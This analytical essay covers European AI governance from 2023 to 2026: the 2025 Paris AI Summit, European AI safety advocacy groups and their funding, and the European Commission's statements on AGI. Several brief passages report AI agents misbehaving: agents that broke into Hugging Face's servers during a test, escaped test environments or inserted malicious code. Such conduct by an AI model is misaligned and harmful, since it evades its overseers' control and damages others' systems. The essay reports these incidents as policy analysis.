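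American officials also had only about two and a half weeks to influence the declaration's wording under Donald Trump, who took office on 20 January. EU governments had all endorsed it by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that the final text was identical to a draft leaked the week before the summit. The working groups on the five themes had been meeting since the summer of 2024, when Joe Biden was president. France could still have anticipated the new mood after the November election, and Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks that governments at the summit were adapting to it. Vance's speech reinforced a change that the hosts had already made.

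Reich lists French ambition, the open-source movement and DeepSeek's success as causes, but not American pressure. DeepSeek came to worldwide attention only in January, too late to shape the programme, but it helps explain why so many speakers talked about a race.

**The official reason for the shift was to include more countries and address harms that AI already causes.** "We're broadening the conversation, compared to Bletchley Park", Bouverot said. The French organisers pointed out that only seven countries took part in all the main international initiatives on AI, while 119 took part in none. At the summit, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned against a world of "haves and have-nots" (*Secretary-General, at Action Summit, urges working together so AI expedites sustainable development*, 2025). India's role as co-chair, the platform for public-interest AI and the wording of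 the declaration suggest that the organisers were sincere.

A text that 60 governments can sign within a few days rarely contains a difficult promise, so the summit's statement was as vague about energy and jobs as it was about safety. The scientists also had to leave the main hall, which the need for broad agreement does not explain.

The explanations are compatible. Probably, inclusion shaped the themes and the guest list, industrial policy set the tone of the speeches, and disbelief kept loss of control off the agenda.

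### MacCarthy's defence

Bouverot defended the summit's narrower aims by saying, "We don't want to solve everything—we can't, nobody can". She denied that France had changed the global conversation, and she was happy that people now preferred to discuss practical effects.

Mark MacCarthy (2025), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, discusses the change in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. He thinks that after the open letters of 2023, politicians were embarrassed to endorse fears of extinction but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted the phrase "AI safety", which could cover both those fears and ordinary dangers. In his view, the far-fetched risks then distracted from serious ones that regulators must handle at the level of the model: amateurs making chemical or biological weapons, large-scale disinformation and new kinds of cyberattack. He saw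 Paris as a chance to separate the two, and welcomed the British government's decision, days after the summit, to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

MacCarthy does not argue for deregulation, and his list of real risks is close to the one in the EU's later Code of Practice, apart from loss of control. But the Paris declaration does little for his priorities. It mentions disinformation only in general terms and leaves out weapons and cyberattacks. He regretted that Britain had not signed, although Britain refused partly because the text neglected national security, which he wanted governments to address. The best support for his reading is a half-day exercise the organisers planned alongside the summit, for 250 to 300 AI developers and cybersecurity experts, on handling attacks that involve AI.

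A later incident also weakened his distinction between real and speculative risks in one respect. Hugging Face signed the declaration in February 2025. Seventeen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, which was both a cyberattack and a failure of control.

### Whether present harms gained

Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, observed that discussion of current harms, "requiring no flights of fancy", was "also notably muted" in Paris. This counts against the distraction argument, which implies that people whom AI is already harming should have benefited when the summit stopped discussing extinction.

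He is one observer, and he works on extreme risks, so he had reasons to be disappointed. Some evidence counts against his view. Milmo (2025) reported in the Guardian article *‘Engine of inequality’* that Bouverot's opening speech dealt with the environmental impact of AI and that inequality came up in the first exchanges. The programme gave work, culture and public-interest AI more space than they had at Bletchley. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp, the heads of AlgorithmWatch, thought that the debate on sustainable AI had entered international politics for good.

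But critics with no interest in extinction risk made a similar complaint. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, attended as delegates. They believed the summit should have interrupted the boosterism around AI, but thought the "false urgency of the global AI arms race" was about to eclipse that purpose. CSIS noted that Macron's examples of a European model of AI were intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children. He did not mention fundamental rights, which had been at the centre of EU policy since 2020. The organisers had promised discussion of discrimination, but the declaration that leaders signed did not contain the word and gave people like the parents caught in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal nothing to rely on.

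Much of the time freed in Paris by taking extinction off the agenda went to investment. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) concludes that competition had replaced safety as policymakers' main concern, and on the second day the EU presented a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. This counts against the simple version of the distraction argument, in which less time on extinction means more time on present harms. A single summit cannot refute the argument as a whole, since present harms might have received even less attention if extinction had stayed on the agenda.

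Critics of AGI talk could adapt their argument to this by saying that the promise of enormously powerful AI distracts governments whether it comes with a warning of extinction or an offer of data centres, because both make ordinary complaints about welfare software seem minor. That version fits what happened in Paris better. It also makes Macron's sales pitch part of the problem, along with Altman's and Amodei's.

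## How AI safety advocates in Europe responded

After the Paris summit, Europe's AI safety advocates faced opposition both from critics of AGI talk, who regarded their warnings as marketing or distraction, and from governments, which wanted to talk about investment. The advocates share the critics' distrust of AI companies, and conclude that outsiders should check what the companies are building.

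### The organisations

The richest of these groups, the Future of Life Institute, is American. The institute, which organised the pause letter, had only two people working on the EU in January 2022, when Brakel and Uuk invited questions on an online forum and advertised for a third. Its *About us* page lists two priorities in Europe, the beneficial development of AI and the regulation of lethal autonomous weapons. It has since advertised a job in Brussels working on enforcement of the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. The Future Society, a smaller non-profit that wants to "align AI through better governance", also lobbies in Brussels, but LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), which republishes the EU's lobbying register, gives the same Boston address for its head office and its EU office.

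Two groups work from Paris. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) began in March 2024 to spread a "culture of AI safety" in France and Europe. It soon had eight employees, taught at the École normale supérieure and ran ten-day training camps. SaferAI develops methods for assessing and managing AI risks, and rates how well the leading companies manage risk, according to the OECD profile of its founder, Siméon Campos. Campos also works on technical standards in European and international bodies. He drew no salary at first and lived on other grants, according to Manifund, a website for funding such projects.

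KIRA is a Berlin non-profit whose German name means "centre for AI risks and impacts". It was funded mainly by donations in 2025, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). In the Netherlands, the Existential Risk Observatory, founded in Amsterdam in 2021, tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks. PauseAI, which the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in 2023, campaigns for a halt to the most powerful models.

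### The case for outside checks

CeSIA's *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* answers the marketing argument by comparing AI to banking before the 2008 financial crisis. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told central bankers in Jackson Hole that new financial products had not made the world safer. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the premise "slightly Luddite". Three years later, large banks collapsed. Banks had used their own statistical models to decide how much capital they needed, and firms had paid the credit rating agencies that graded their products.

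In finance, governments concluded that people who profit from a product should not measure its danger, but nobody dismissed the risk as a sales pitch. CeSIA draws the same conclusion about AI companies, which mostly write their own safety rules and choose their own limits. It wants binding rules, and evaluations that do not depend on a company's goodwill. On this view, Europe would still need inspectors even if Kristian Kersting is entirely right about why Altman and Amodei issue warnings.

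The comparison is a stronger argument for inspection than for believing that a catastrophe is likely. Banks had failed many times before 2005, so supervisors knew what a failure looked like, whereas no AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale the advocates fear. CeSIA also chose an example of a warning that proved correct, although many economists have predicted crashes that never came.

The advocates' second argument rests on uncertainty about timing. In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* (2025), Philip Fox and Anton Leicht, both then at KIRA, wrote that the United States and China were betting that AI would become central to the economy and to military power within a few years. They argued that Germany did not have to make the same bet to see that it would be left out if the two countries were right. They wanted a state institute to study the most advanced models,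 with a budget similar to that of its British counterpart, about €60 million a year.

The institute would cost €600 million over ten years. By a rough calculation, if it had a 5% chance of preventing a disaster, it would pay for itself if that disaster would have cost more than €12 billion. If the chance were only 0.1%, the disaster would have to cost more than €600 billion. A critic can therefore reject the institute by arguing that the chance is tiny or that the institute would not prevent anything, but it isn't enough to say that AGI is probably decades away.

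Fox and Leicht also argue that a country needs its own experts more if it has no leading laboratories. Without them, Germany would depend on Washington or London to share what their institutes discover, and might not hear in time if the discovery mainly concerned American or British interests. Other governments would also hesitate to share findings that nobody in Berlin could judge. This seems right, though the lack of laboratories also makes such experts harder to find, as Senén Barro's complaint about Spanish universities suggests.

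### Before and after the summit

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in the days before the summit. Alistair Knott, a computer scientist from New Zealand, summarised several of the talks in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*. The economist Joseph Stiglitz said that the main problem with AI was political, because companies' interests differ from society's. The Filipino journalist Maria Ressa blamed recommendation algorithms for an online world that rewards lying. Kate Crawford, who studies the environmental impact of AI, wanted regulators to make companies account fully for their energy use and suggested adding climate damage to the risks they must assess under the AI Act.

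Max Tegmark, the Swedish-American physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, said specialised tools could provide most of the benefits people want, such as better medicine. He said an American race with China to build AGI would be a "suicide race". He contrasted AI companies with drug makers, who don't tell their regulator that next year's product is inevitable.

A single conference thus covered inequality, disinformation, energy use and loss of control, which is a small piece of evidence against the distraction argument. But it had no visible effect on the heads of government. Knott asked how anything from the side events could get into the agreements that leaders signed. Nothing from them could get into the declaration, because EU governments had endorsed it before the summit opened.

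European safety advocates were disappointed after the Paris summit, but they disagreed about how much had been lost. In *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, Torchio (2025) called Macron's wider agenda "commendable" and welcomed the investment. She objected that the declaration contained no substantial commitment on safety even though the International AI Safety Report had just appeared. She thought Europe should treat the new interest in growth as an opportunity, stay in the summit series and refuse to weaken its laws. In particular, she opposed dropping the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people claim compensation for harm done by AI. The Commission withdrew the proposal later that year.

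Campos and Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's head of policy, were gloomier about the summit but more hopeful about what might follow. In their commentary for RUSI, they called the Paris summit a successful fundraiser and warned of an "AI safety winter". They took Britain's refusal to sign the declaration as a sign that it would defend the work begun at Bletchley, which was a generous interpretation of Britain's stated reasons. They also imagined Britain and the EU forming a bloc of "safe AI champions".

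They also proposed splitting future summits into two tracks, one for the risks of frontier models and one for AI in the public interest. They suggested following the example of nuclear power if that failed. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met at a conference in Geneva in 1955 to discuss its civilian uses, and their contact later helped governments talk about its dangers. The comparison is imperfect because the hosts in Paris doubted that the danger existed, whereas everyone in Geneva knew what a nuclear weapon could do.

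Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was unusual in also complaining about present harms, which he thought the summit had neglected too. Stuart Russell made the strongest criticism when Transformer leaked the declaration the week before the summit, calling the declaration's omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". At a workshop of national AI safety institutes, speakers called the summit a wasted opportunity and said that the companies should have presented their safety procedures for others to criticise.

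### Working on the rules

The advocates have had their clearest success in Brussels, in technical work that few voters follow. KIRA says in its entry on the AI Act in the German Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2026), that it pressed legislators to include general-purpose AI in a law that originally covered only narrow systems. The Future of Life Institute claims in its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) that its years of policy work helped shape the Act. Outsiders support the institute's claim, which matters because lobbyists tend to exaggerate their influence. According to NEWS.am's summary of a Politico report, the institute influenced some of the most disputed parts of the Act, and Google and Microsoft were on the losing side. Kai Zenner, who advised a conservative member of the European Parliament on the law, found the institute's staff pragmatic and competent, though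 "sometimes a bit too worried about technology".

The advocates then turned to the Code of Practice. KIRA's founder, Daniel Privitera, was a vice-chair for its chapter on safety and security, according to AIDAQ's *Daniel Privitera*, a conference biography. CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, says in his CV, Segerie (2026), that he was an official evaluator for the Code on harmful manipulation. CeSIA says that the drafters adopted some of its recommendations. The final Code made the assessment of loss of control compulsory, as the advocates wanted, though outsiders cannot tell how much they influenced that decision. People who wanted the assessment of discrimination to be compulsory too could fairly object that the head of an advocacy group helped to write the chapter that omitted it.

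The Code requires each company to define its own limits on acceptable systemic risk, and CeSIA complains that these differ. For AI systems that speed up AI research, OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold acceleration and Anthropic's is twofold, according to CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*. A model that made research three times as fast would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, putting the more cautious company at a disadvantage. CeSIA wants the companies' safety staff to agree on common thresholds that regulators can then enforce. Participants in a pilot workshop in October 2024 agreed that harmonisation was needed.

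### Red lines

CeSIA's best-known project is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which it launched in September 2025 with The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley. The red lines would be international limits that no AI developer may cross and no government may let anyone cross. Maria Ressa presented the call at the UN General Assembly, and Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council about it the same week. Twelve Nobel laureates, ten former heads of state and more than 90 organisations signed it.

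In late 2025, CeSIA published a plan to turn these signatures into a binding agreement within a year. CeSIA wanted a G7 statement in June 2026, a place on the agenda of a UN meeting in July and a General Assembly resolution in September. The G7 statement would have committed governments to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if an extreme warning sign appeared. CeSIA chose this request because it would be easier for governments to accept than an immediate slowdown.

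The plan was ambitious for an organisation with so little money. CeSIA asked online donors for at least $150,000, and nine days before the deadline it had raised nothing. A charity adviser, Longview Philanthropy, had recommended it for $2 million over two years, but none of that had arrived. Other groups with similar aims that work at the UN told CeSIA they would not work on red lines. CeSIA argued that donors should fund it because nobody else would do the job, but these experienced UN campaigners may also have doubted that the plan could work.

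CeSIA described seven levels of success, from learning something useful to a UN resolution that opens negotiations. The call clearly achieved the second level, greater awareness among policymakers. When CeSIA advertised for staff in May 2026, it still cited the launch and the signatures as the campaign's achievements.

### Arguments from security and sovereignty

Fox and Leicht do not mention extinction in their article. The institute they propose would spot new trends in AI, advise the German government on national security and do technical research on threats. It would deliberately not study AI's effects on society in general or write new regulations. They note that in 2024 Germany joined nine other countries and the EU in recommending such institutes, but that Germany and Italy were the only signatories missing from the resulting international network. In their view, the European AI Office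 could not take the place of a German institute because the EU has no mandate for national security.

This approach suits governments that consider extinction far-fetched. The organisers of France's summit had dismissed science fiction. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) reports that France created a national institute to evaluate the security of AI as the summit week opened. CeSIA says it advised the government on setting up such an institute. The organisation has also joined the Paris Peace Forum in asking public and private funders how they support research on both AI safety and cybersecurity, a subject that France chose to promote during its G7 presidency.

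Security arguments can lead to weaker checks on AI companies. Fox and Leicht want a German institute with no regulatory powers because they expect companies to trust it more and cooperate on sensitive matters. If a company refused to hand over a dangerous model, the institute could not force it to. CeSIA, by contrast, wants evaluations that do not depend on companies' cooperation. Arthur Mensch also appeals to sovereignty, but to argue that Europe should build more powerful models of its own.

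### Alliances, surveys and protest

The advocates share some aims with the rights groups, as the joint letter of 2025 against delaying the AI Act showed. In the United States, the Future of Life Institute formed a coalition against deepfakes with the National Organization for Women. CeSIA criticised the Digital Omnibus in the spring of 2026 for postponing the duties on high-risk systems, which suggests that it wants governments to consider more than the risk of extinction.

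CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* presents a survey that the group commissioned from the pollster OpinionWay. Only 8% of French respondents wanted to accelerate AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it. Three-quarters feared losing control of some AI systems, and 78% worried that AI could help someone design chemical or biological weapons. Respondents also worried about deepfakes, scams and biased algorithms, so in France, as in the Zurich experiments, concern about catastrophic risks went together with concern about more immediate harms.

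The headline makes the public sound more hostile to AI than it is, since half the respondents chose neither acceleration nor a sharp slowdown. Asked to choose between "safety, rights and ethics" and "performance and innovation", 62% chose the first and 21% the second. The first option combined both camps' concerns, so the result does not show which concerns voters care about more. Nearly eight in ten supported international agreements to ban uses and abilities of AI that threaten human life or basic rights, but hardly anyone would defend such threats. A question that mentioned a downside, such as slower economic growth, would have tested that support better.

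CeSIA uses the survey figures to argue that French and European leaders are out of step with voters and that France has a "democratic mandate" to act. It told potential recruits that the gap between citizens and institutions was "underexploited". But the passage of the Omnibus suggests that public worry alone is not enough to change a law.

PauseAI makes its case through public protests. It held its first in May 2023 outside Microsoft's office in Brussels, and its supporters have since demonstrated around several of the AI summits. Protests can show politicians that some people care enough to give up their free time, which surveys do not show. The protesters have not obtained the pause they want. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 followed misbehaviour by its own agents, so they are not evidence that the protests worked.

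### American ideas and American money

Critics suspect that these groups represent Silicon Valley's anxieties rather than Europe's. According to NEWS.am's account, Politico mentioned the Future of Life Institute's ties to Silicon Valley and the worry that its attention to unlikely threats could distract from more pressing ones.

The money partly supports the suspicion. The Future Society had a budget of about €2 million in 2023, and five donors supplied 96% of it, according to the figures in LobbyFacts:

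| Donor | Amount in 2023 |
|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 |

At least three of the five funders are American, and together those three gave 45% of the budget. Between August 2022 and June 2024, the register also listed seven meetings with members of commissioners' offices, five of them about the AI Act. Two of the seven entries may describe the same meeting.

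The Future of Life Institute is much larger. Its *Finances* puts its 2025 spending at $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. The institute spent $5.8 million on media and outreach alone, more than twice The Future Society's whole budget for 2023. Elon Musk funded its first AI safety grant programme, and its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

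This funding also connects groups that may look independent. The Future of Life Institute helped fund The Future Society, which then launched the red lines call with CeSIA. When several such organisations support the same demand, a minister should give their agreement less weight than agreement among unconnected groups. The same applies to company heads who share an incentive.

The Future of Life Institute replies that it takes no money from large technology companies, from any company trying to build AGI or from governments, and that Vitalik Buterin, its largest donor, has no role in its decisions. In 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from the institute's political work, warning that big campaigns on AI safety could lead to authoritarian rule or a global backlash, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. This supports the institute's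 claim of independence from him, because it would probably have avoided a public split if it obeyed him.

One of the institute's five directors, the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, has donated to it and was an early investor in Anthropic. The institute says that he follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. The ban on superintelligence that it calls for would also damage Anthropic's business, so his investment does not easily explain its position. But people who distrust Mensch because he owns part of Mistral can reasonably ask about Tallinn's shares too.

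Some of the money is European. CeSIA has named Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform, and a Swedish foundation among its donors, and the European Commission's Erasmus+ programme has paid for some of its training camps. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank with a programme on advanced AI, received its first funding from two foundations, one of them part of the philanthropy of its Dutch co-founder, Steven Schuurman. The centre says this money covers its basic costs for five years. Schuurman also made his fortune in software, so an objection to rich technologists paying for policy research would apply to him as well and has little to do with America.

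The charge that the ideas are foreign is weaker still. Stiglitz and Crawford work in the United States, and European rights groups cite American researchers, such as those at the AI Now Institute, without anyone calling the groups' concerns foreign. An idea's origin does not affect whether it is true, but it may affect whom its supporters can claim to speak for. CeSIA's survey helps the organization most on this point because the respondents were French.

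### Whether to say "extinction"

The advocates disagree about how openly to discuss AGI and extinction. Tegmark told the Paris conference that AGI would be "game over" for humanity. His institute's 2025 statement named superintelligence and listed extinction among the dangers. Prince Harry and more than a thousand others signed it. The Decoder describes the statement as a call for a ban, but Russell, who signed it, said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only proposed requiring adequate safety measures.

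CeSIA began with a different approach, saying that it generally showed officials failures that researchers had already demonstrated and avoided theoretical ideas such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. It had tested safeguards, which are programs meant to detect attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. Every safeguard detected fewer than 34.2% of the attempts in at least one set. Officials can understand this result without having an opinion about AGI, and it was not open to Anne Bouverot's charge of science fiction.

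CeSIA has sometimes raised the larger danger too. It says it was the first organisation to present on loss of control at the headquarters of major international bodies, and it told potential donors that 2026 might be the last chance to act before AI outpaced the rules. It published all this, so it was not hiding anything from officials. But a sceptical minister who had heard only about faulty safeguards might feel misled on learning what the speakers feared most.

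Campos and Touzet write about "risk management", and Fox and Leicht about national security. Such language gets advocates into meetings where Tegmark's might not, and it does not require anyone to believe a forecast. But officials may fund only the work it describes. An institute that Germany set up to study attacks by foreign rivals would have good reason to test whether a model can write malicious code, but less reason to test whether the model obeys the people who run it.

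## What the European Commission has said about AGI, 2023 to 2026

The European Commission, which proposes the EU's laws and manages most of its budget, has never settled on a view of AGI. In a September 2023 speech to the European Parliament, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the statement warning of extinction from AI. Three months earlier, one of her vice-presidents had called extinction unlikely. In 2025 von der Leyen predicted that AI would soon approach human reasoning, and in 2026 she wanted the companies building the most advanced models to slow down.

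### Extinction and discrimination in 2023

Margrethe Vestager, then in charge of EU competition policy, told the BBC in June 2023 that a risk of extinction from AI probably exists, "but I think the likelihood is quite small" (*Discrimination bigger concern from AI than human extinction, says EU*). She gave the interview the day before Parliament voted on its version of the AI Act. She worried more about a bank or a social services office treating people worse because of their gender, colour or postcode. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had already shown that this fear was realistic.

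Whether a small risk of extinction is a lesser concern than discrimination depends on how small it is, and Vestager gave no figure. She had a better argument against the pause demanded in the March open letter. She said that "No-one can enforce it" and that some developers could use a pause to get ahead of those who stopped. She wanted every developer to accept the same guardrails, and was working with the US government on a voluntary code of conduct. She was equally pragmatic about the AI Act, preferring 80% of what she wanted now to 100% never.

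Von der Leyen chose a different emphasis that September in her State of the Union address, in which the Commission's president sets out plans for the year ahead. She read out the whole extinction statement to illustrate the "very real threats" of AI. She said that AI was developing faster than even its developers had anticipated, and proposed an international panel on its risks and benefits, modelled on the UN's climate panel, but nothing aimed specifically at preventing extinction. Her "number one priority" was human-centric, transparent and responsible AI, which was consistent with Vestager's position. She also offered AI start-ups the use of European supercomputers.

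Vestager and von der Leyen ranked the dangers differently, and neither seems to have persuaded the other. Their views did not strictly contradict each other, since an unlikely danger can still deserve an international effort.

In another speech that year, on making frontier AI safe, von der Leyen spoke more like an engineer. According to the text on the Commission's website, she said that "complex algorithms can never be exhaustively tested", so developers must act swiftly when problems occur, both before and after a model goes on the market. She hoped that everyone would have systems for this within five years. This concern doesn't depend on any forecast of AGI, and it fits the incidents of 2026 better than the extinction statement does.

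### The forecast of 2025

At the Paris summit in February 2025, von der Leyen said that "some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). In April the Commission wrote in its AI Continent plan that the next generation of frontier models was expected to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", but did not specify who expected it. On 20 May, von der Leyen presented the forecast about human reasoning as her own, telling the EU's budget conference, "Now we expect this to happen already next year". Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* reproduces the passage.

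Within three months, "some expect" had become "we expect". The deadline had also moved from February 2026 ("within a year", said in February 2025) to the end of 2026 ("next year"). The Lifeboat Foundation, an American non-profit, went further in its headline for the passage, because a machine can approach human reasoning without reaching human level.

Von der Leyen wanted the EU's seven-year budget for 2028 to 2034 to respond quickly to new technology. Uncertainty about what AI will do by 2034 is already a good reason to keep the budget flexible, so she did not need the forecast. By naming a year, she made her argument depend on a claim that she would have to defend.

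A request for Commission documents then revealed that the forecast came from statements by Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman. All three ran companies that would benefit if governments believed it. Amodei's widely reported forecast was also more cautious than hers, since he said only that AGI could come as early as 2026. Someone who thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in a given year can truthfully say that it could come then, but not that they expect it to.

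The Commission also had access to the International AI Safety Report, which the EU backed, and the AAAI survey, both published earlier that year. Von der Leyen would have learned from either that specialists disagreed, though not what to expect in 2026.

On 10 November 2025, more than 70 AI scientists from around the world wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, they asked her to retract her comment on AI, diligently evaluate the marketing claims of AI products, and seek impartial scientific evidence. One of them, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said that by promoting hype during a "dangerous bubble", the Commission risked harmful policies and wasted public funds. A week later, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) reported in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that more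 than 200 scientists and scholars had signed the letter. The letter called the claims of technology executives "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives and not rigorous science".

A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ that the Commission was saying only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, and was not predicting human-level AI next year. The spokesperson added that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios, not "guessing the future".

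The Commission did not answer the scientists' complaint. They had objected to the claim that AI would approach human reasoning, and the Commission denied having made the stronger claim that AI would reach human level. Planning for several scenarios is sensible, but von der Leyen had presented only one in May. The Commission also did not address the sources of the forecast, which were the scientists' best evidence. Her prediction has since held up well under the interpretations closest to her wording, but the Commission could not have known that in November 2025. It could have provided the impartial evidence the scientists requested without retracting anything.

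### Whether such forecasts steer public money

Shrishak and Abeba Birhane, who leads an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, argue that speculation about AGI has become policy and that taxpayers pay for it. Their examples include GPT@EC, the Commission's generative AI project, which it expects to cost about €7 million over three years. The project runs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services, for which the Commission paid nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. The Commission's Apply AI strategy also asks organisations to think "AI first" by considering AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions.

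They also point to environmental harm. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and 48% of the Dublin region's in 2023. Ireland's environmental regulator has warned that the country is not on course to meet its 2030 emissions targets.

Few of these costs depend on anyone believing in AGI. The Commission was paying for cloud services in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and data centres were using 22% of Ireland's electricity before von der Leyen made her forecast. Commission staff can use a chatbot to summarise documents even if AI never improves again. Shrishak and Birhane may be right that the Commission accepts the usefulness of generative AI too readily, but that is a different mistake from believing AGI is near.

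The proposed AI "gigafactories", huge computing centres where European companies could train advanced models, are a stronger example. In *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the Commission originally promised €20 billion for them, nearly 3,000 times the cost of GPT@EC. Such centres are easier to justify if the next generation of models will bring a leap towards AGI, which people expected, according to the AI Continent plan.

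But von der Leyen presented this investment in Paris in February 2025, before both the plan and her own forecast, and she gave another reason for it. In Reuters' *Quotes from EU chief von der Leyen's AI speech at Paris summit*, she says Europe is not too late to compete with the United States and China, because "global leadership is still up for grabs". A government might build the same centres to keep up with its rivals, without believing in AGI.

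Later events also suggest that the forecast was not the reason for the spending. In September 2026 von der Leyen said that Europe did not have to develop the frontier technology itself. The Commission might then have cut back the gigafactories if they had depended on a race to AGI, but by November it was mobilising around €30 billion for seven of them. Governments find it hard to withdraw large promises, as Bareis and Katzenbach observed of national AI strategies, so the forecast may have helped to start a programme that now continues without it. Little has come of the promises so far, because member states are still arguing about the next EU budget.

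The documents therefore show that company heads influenced a sentence in a speech. As evidence of influence on spending, Shrishak and Birhane have mostly found shared language. Internal papers explaining how the Commission arrived at €20 billion, or a draft showing that an AGI forecast changed a figure, would make their case stronger. A request like the one that revealed the sources of the May forecast might obtain them.

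### The State of the Union speech of 2026

In June 2026, after the US government had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, von der Leyen joined the G7 lunch in Evian with the heads of the AI companies. She wanted Europeans to be able to use the best models safely, and compared AI to aviation, saying "we test planes before flying them". Three months later, she also wanted the AI companies to slow down.

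In her *State of the Union 2026 Address* on 16 September, von der Leyen (2026) focused on European independence and promised a Europe "that has the power to act". According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026), she named AI and climate change as the two issues that would decide Europe's future prosperity and security.

She warned mainly about hacking, saying that companies were developing models that would allow it "on a level we never thought possible", and that adversaries would soon have them. She also warned about self-improving models, which can help build more capable versions of themselves, and cited AI agents that had escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code. Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026) quotes her as adding that developers had been "ringing the alarm" since the Hugging Face incident, and that the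 chief executives of the most advanced companies were telling the EU it was time "to pace the frontier".

This phrase came from *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Amodei had published four days earlier. Von der Leyen did not name the executives, but she said, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too". Those people disagreed with each other, however. Altman agreed with Amodei, but Mark Zuckerberg and Arthur Mensch did not, and Huang, whose opinion had helped support her forecast in 2025, dismissed the talk of catastrophe. If she believed governments should follow the industry's opinion, she needed to explain why she had followed only part of it.

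She promised to invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how the EU could "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (quoted in The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). She gave no date for the meeting. "Support" was a modest word, since her officials had gained the power six weeks earlier to restrict the sale of a dangerous model. She also announced joint work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluating models, verification, early warning and AI security.

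Von der Leyen's warnings about adversaries are in tension with her support for pacing. If hostile states are nine months behind the American laboratories and advance mainly by copying or stealing their models, a six-month slowdown in California would delay them too, giving European hospitals and power companies six more months to repair their software. If those states build their own models, the slowdown would only narrow the gap. Vestager made nearly the same objection to a pause in 2023, and some American officials were making it about China in the week of the speech. Von der Leyen's proposed work on verification might eventually answer the objection by letting governments check whether other developers had slowed down too.

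### Profiting from other people's models

In the same speech, von der Leyen argued that Europeans could get the most value from frontier technology without developing it themselves. She compared AI to the printing press, which a German invented and people all over Western Europe then mastered. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, call her argument a major shift from the previous year's address, in which she had described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. The Commission would concentrate on health, transport, farming and food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space, where European companies have their own high-quality data.

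The comparison leaves out the problem of dependence. A printer in Venice who had built a press could keep using it whatever happened in Mainz, but a European company that uses a model in California can lose it overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. Open-weight models are much more like printing presses. Von der Leyen seems to have seen the problem, because she also said that Europe needed more computing power and its own AI capabilities, particularly for national security. She gave no figures for these plans.

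She also did not say how much value AI would add. Her main example was breast cancer screening, which she said reduces deaths by 30% to 40% among the women who attend. As Help Net Security points out, that is the benefit of screening itself. She said AI helps doctors find more cancers and find them earlier, but not how much this adds to the benefit. Her claim is more modest than a forecast of human reasoning, but it also needs evidence.

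### Two speeches, many of the same sources

Critics of the 2025 forecast could make some of the same complaints about the 2026 speech, though its evidence was better.

| | Budget speech, May 2025 | State of the Union, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | AI will approach human reasoning in 2026 | New models will make hacking far more powerful, and self-improving models are increasingly dangerous |
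| Company heads behind it | Amodei, Huang and Altman, as a document request revealed | Chief executives whom she did not name |
| Other evidence she gave | None | Agents that escaped or inserted malicious code |
| What she wanted | A more flexible EU budget | A slower frontier, joint work on testing, and wider use of AI |

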